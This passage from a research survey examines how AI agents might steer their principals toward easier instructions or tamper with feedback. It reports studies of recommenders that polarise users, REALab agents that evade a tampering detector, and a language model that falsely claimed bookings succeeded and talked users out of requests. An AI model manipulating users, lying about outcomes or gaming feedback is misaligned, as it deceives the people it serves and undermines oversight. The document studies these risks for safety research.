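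With the standing goal, an agent of any of these designs prefers to steer, for the same reason as a current-RF agent with that goal. Hudson's performance theorem guarantees this, because if steering is the best action under the original goal, it is also the best action under the transformed one. Hudson relies on the original goal to give the agent a reason to keep people informed enough to request shutdown when they should. By the same reasoning, the original goal would also have to discourage the agent from seeking trillions of easy instructions, a worry Hudson raises.

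If each request counts as a correction, every design except the factual planner prefers to search. Under utility indifference, for example, the robot scores the leading question by what it would earn if the principal didn't change the request. It would then have one action left to look for a diamond, so the question scores 0.25.

Causal indifference produces higher scores because it adds up two imagined cases, one where the principal still wants diamonds and one where they have switched to rocks. An even better plan for this robot is to fetch a rock before anyone asks for one. This plan scores 2.25 if a rock already on the pile satisfies a later request for rocks. The robot still favours the easy job, even though it isn't influencing its principal. It would search for diamonds first if the designers gave the imagined switch less than a fifth of the total weight.

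Treating every request as a correction also removes the robot's reason to ask honest questions, which a TI-ignoring agent lacks too. If the robot has to ask something anyway, it has no reason to prefer the neutral wording. Designers who want the robot to check what its principal means would have to give it another reason to do so.

For a general assistant, the standing goal is probably the more natural choice, since people make many requests and only occasionally need to replace the goal. In that case, protecting the stop button can make steering more attractive. Suppose the principal may notice the leading question and shut the robot down before it can fetch anything. An ordinary robot obeys if the principal is more likely than not to notice. The four protected designs are easier to stop, but they leave the loss from shutdown out of the comparison, so the threat of shutdown doesn't deter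 them from steering, even when the principal is very likely to notice.

Under utility indifference, the robot can also get an easy instruction without persuading anyone, by arranging to be shut down whenever it gets a hard one. Suppose the principal hasn't asked for anything yet and is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. A neutral question followed by one attempt at the job is worth 0.625 on average. But if the robot arranges for someone to press its shutdown button whenever the answer is "diamonds", it values the same question at 1, because it considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Causal indifference avoids this problem, since an agent that imagines someone setting the button from outside doesn't treat an unpressed button as evidence about the answer. With the standing goal, however, such an agent would still ask the leading question.

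## Experiments on agents that influence users or feedback

Researchers have trained agents in settings where the agents could change a user or the user's feedback. No principal in these settings gives orders like "bring rocks", so each result's relevance to steering depends on what the agent could influence and what reward it received for doing so.

### Recommenders that polarize their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that recommend news and social media posts. The recommender keeps a record of its recent recommendations and the user's clicks, and it earns reward for clicks. A diagram with only records, recommendations and rewards would leave something out, as the example of two students shows. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests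 her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node for the user's hidden interests, which what the user reads can change. This creates a new path:

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

They define "user tampering" as *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some step. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations didn't affect interests.

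The definition of exploiting compares two training runs, so it doesn't require deciding what the system intended. But it doesn't separate good influence from bad. A recommender that learned to ration someone's favourite topic so that they wouldn't tire of it would also count as exploiting. We could apply the same test to the robot by training a second copy with a principal whose answers it can't affect. That copy would have no reason to ask leading questions, but also no reason to give honest warnings.

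In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each type of article. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. When the recommender shows left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on social media studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, though they simplified it greatly.

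They trained a recommender with Q-learning on five types of user. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy with three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles and found out what the user liked.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on.
3. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing articles to users who were now more likely to click on them.

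It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, it mostly recommended what they already liked. It used the same strategy on types of users it hadn't seen in training.

The arithmetic resembles that of the leading question, which uses up an action to make later ones more rewarding. Showing the strong left user only left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average (30 × 0.4). If *m* right-wing articles are enough to bring the user to the limit, the expected total is 0.1*m* + 0.75(30 − *m*) clicks, which is more than 12 as long as *m* is 16 or less. If *m* were 8, the expected total would be 17.3.

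Polarizing users on purpose may not have earned the recommender much extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. That policy earned similar rewards, although its random recommendations must also have polarized some users by chance. Q-learning still produced the polarizing strategy each time they retrained it.

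This simulation shows an agent giving up reward now to make its user easier to satisfy later. But the user never asks for anything, and the recommender changes what the user likes, whereas a leading question may change only what the principal says.

### The user as part of the environment

Everitt and colleagues would look for tampering in the reward function or the data that trains it. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers, so polarizing a user doesn't change it. They call user tampering a form of "transition tampering" because the user's interests help determine the next state of the world.

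| | Reward function tampering | User tampering |
|---|---|---|
| What the hidden parameter determines | how much reward a state earns | how the user responds to an action |
| Whether the agent can change its true value | no, only the implemented version | yes |
| Role of the user | source of the reward function | part of the environment |

Steering fits the first column when each instruction produces a new reward function. When the robot has a standing goal of delivering whatever the principal last asked for, talking the principal into liking rocks is user tampering. "User tampering" is a more useful label than "gaming" because it identifies what the robot changed.

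The new category doesn't cover every leading question. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat a path as intended and safe if it runs only through recorded states. A principal who says "rocks" just to be agreeable hasn't changed their interests or beliefs, so the path runs from the question to the recorded instruction to the reward. That would look like an ordinary way to earn reward in this kind of diagram.

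Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that most remedies for reward function tampering don't carry over. TI-considering, direct learning and counterfactual agents rely on the assumption that the hidden parameter gives the agent no information about how the world will develop. But a user's interests help predict clicks, and a recommender that kept no record of clicks couldn't learn anything. Current-RF agents have the same problem here as with a standing goal, because the reward function will still count clicks tomorrow.

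Kasirzadeh and Evans think a TI-ignoring design is more promising. Designers would model the user's current preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, so the recommender would earn no extra reward by changing the user. But if the user became interested in politics independently, the recommender would keep serving their old interests. To update the model safely, designers would have to separate natural changes from those the recommender caused, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem.

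### Short-sighted learners that still change their users

An agent benefits from polarizing users only over several steps, so designers might try training it to optimize only for the next step. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that this can fail even when the designers don't change the objective.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users. It might do the latter by changing people's interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Similarly, a robot could get easier instructions without changing what any user asks for, by disappointing everyone who wants diamonds until only people who want rocks still use it.

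Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the score, and *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. Designers often rely on keeping a present incentive hidden. Krueger and colleagues built two very small problems to test whether it stays hidden.

In the prediction problem, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for both if it isn't trying to influence them. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero next time. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error and removes an error equal to the other number's variance. This reduces total error in the long run if that variance is more than 0.25, but a learner that considers only the current guess shouldn't learn this.

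The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

Simple learners almost always behaved as intended. However, many populations learned to cooperate under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still short-sighted, but the selection favoured those whose earlier moves had put them in a good position. Even without this selection, Q-learning behaved in an unintended way in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it gave cooperation credit for rewards that the previous move had earned.

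They then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and how often users visited depended on how well the recommendations suited them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers had built some shift into the simulation, so the finding is about how much the training method added.

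They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't benefit from changes it has made. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the baseline in most versions of the small problems, but did not work well in the news simulation.

The same thing could happen with instructions. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of an assistant, each on single replies, and keeps the version whose users are satisfied most often over a month. If one version happens to lead people toward easier requests, the company may select it for that reason without noticing. Krueger and colleagues' experiments show that selection between models can reward long-term effects that the training objective leaves out, but their simulated users made no requests, so they didn't test this case.

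### Corruptible feedback in REALab

The recommender studies have no separate channel for feedback. REALab, the simulator that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering, has one that the agent can interfere with. In their formal model, the agent sends a query K*ₜ* at each step as well as acting, and two equations determine what comes back:

- true feedback: D*ₜ₊₁* = δ(S*ₜ*, K*ₜ*)
- observed feedback: D̃*ₜ₊₁* = c(S*ₜ₊₁*, K*ₜ*, D*ₜ₊₁*)

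The function δ gives the user's honest answer, and the corruption function c turns it into what the agent receives. If the robot asks what to fetch, the honest answer may be "diamonds", but c depends on the state of the world, and after a leading question it turns that answer into "rocks". The model therefore keeps the distinction between honest and corrupted answers that disappeared when Everitt and colleagues merged their categories in 2021.

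In the simulator, an agent collects apples in a 3D world. It learns its reward from the distance between two blocks, which it can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other also corrupts every later reading.

Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to represent people, among other things. For example, they describe an assistant that persuades users that the services it can easily automate are also the most important ones. This is very close to steering, but the blocks model it only crudely. They can shift all the feedback by a fixed amount, but they can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions, as persuading a user to value rocks would. The agent can also ignore the blocks and still collect apples, while an assistant can hardly do its job without talking to its user.

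### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a remedy with two parts. First, the agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that accounts for the action's long-term consequences. The agent therefore only has to maximize its next rating and gains nothing by setting up later opportunities to tamper. Second, decoupling separates the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

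Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1. Now suppose the agent draws the action it takes separately from the action the supervisor rates, and tampers half the time. Tampering then inflates each rating by 5 on average, whichever action is rated, so working gets 6, tampering gets 5, and the agent learns to work.

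Uesato and colleagues proved that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper if corruption adds the same amount to every rating given in a particular state. They also compared several agents on a task in which small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

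| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learns from true rewards that it can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

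The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy gradient agent, which adjusts its policy directly from the ratings, did no worse. Most of the improvement over standard RL came from using approval at all. Agents with ordinary approval mostly collected apples but interfered with the blocks when they happened to pass nearby, and decoupling reduced this interference.

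The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Soares and colleagues feared this result when they argued against simply penalizing manipulation.

Decoupling would give less protection against steering. Suppose the principal wants diamonds and would honestly rate searching for diamonds at 1 and fetching a rock at 0. After the robot makes a pitch for rocks, the principal rates fetching a rock at 3 and still rates searching at 1. If the robot makes the pitch more than a third of the time, fetching a rock gets the higher average rating, even with decoupling. The robot still gets no credit for the pitch itself, unless the pitch makes the principal approve of pitches. Uesato and colleagues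 acknowledge that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings and fails when an action raises its own rating.

The agents' approval ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor could always identify the best action. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out. The experiment is good evidence that an agent will corrupt feedback it can influence and that decoupling can help, but its agents tampered with ratings and received no instructions that they could have influenced.

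### Language models: ratings and requests

A language model that learns from its users can influence how they rate its answers and what they ask for next. Most of the evidence is about ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closest to producing an induced request. They trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

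Dropping a request that the model can't fulfil makes its task easier. But the model's reward was the user's rating, and the researchers didn't test whether users went on to ask for something easier. The model was also small and old, and other models simulated the users.

Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in a user's values, though they accept that the mathematics allows either label. By that standard, asking a leading question would be gaming. How long an effect lasts matters for repairing it, but it seems a poor way to draw this boundary. An instruction given only because of a leading question can determine a whole day's work, even if the principal's values haven't changed.

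Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) later provided evidence from real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained Meta's chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, which users can add to a message, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each. The version trained most strongly for these reactions got 28% more of them, though they remained rare, at about 0.13% of messages. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a Love reaction, because people often close a conversation with one.

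This behavior influences ratings and may also affect requests. Both versions trained for reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A chatbot that says goodbye early may receive fewer requests, much like a robot that avoids its principal. Nothing suggests that the chatbot was trying to avoid work, since farewells themselves attracted reactions, and Han and colleagues didn't measure how demanding the users' next requests were.

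The wording of a question can also affect the feedback people give. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers tried to shift people's stated preferences by training them and by changing the question. They had some success, although not every shift was statistically significant. This supports the premise that a leading question can change people's feedback, but here the researchers did the influencing rather than an agent, and they were trying to make the feedback more useful for training models.

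In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for wider influence on users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over time. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as the model had written them. Such influence could change what people ask for, but the study doesn't examine whether it makes their requests easier.

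Tests of AI agents often keep the user's goal fixed. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays real coding sessions with simulated users. One model writes down the goals from the original session, and another judges the agent's work against them without reading what the user says. An agent that persuaded its user to accept a smaller task would get no credit for finishing it, so the score is hard to inflate by steering the user. A current-RF agent has nothing to gain from a leading question for much the same reason. But the score alone can't distinguish an agent that steered its user from one that failed at the original task. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses simulated users who are difficult but keep their goals, and *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains simulated users to stick to an assigned task. Tests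 with simulated users who never give up their goals can't show whether an agent would persuade real users to give up theirs.

None of these studies measures how difficult the user's next instruction is, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that does. Such a measurement looks feasible. Let *e*(*i*) be the success rate of a separate reference agent on instruction *i*, and compare the instructions that people give after talking to the agent under test, with policy *p*, with those they give after a neutral conversation, *p*₀:

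increase in ease = Σ*ᵢ* P(*i* | *p*) *e*(*i*) − Σ*ᵢ* P(*i* | *p*₀) *e*(*i*)

If the principal is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, instructions after a neutral question have an average ease of 0.625. A leading question that always gets the principal to ask for rocks raises the average to 1, an increase of 0.375. An honest warning about diamonds could also raise the average, so the researchers would still have to read the conversations to tell the two apart.
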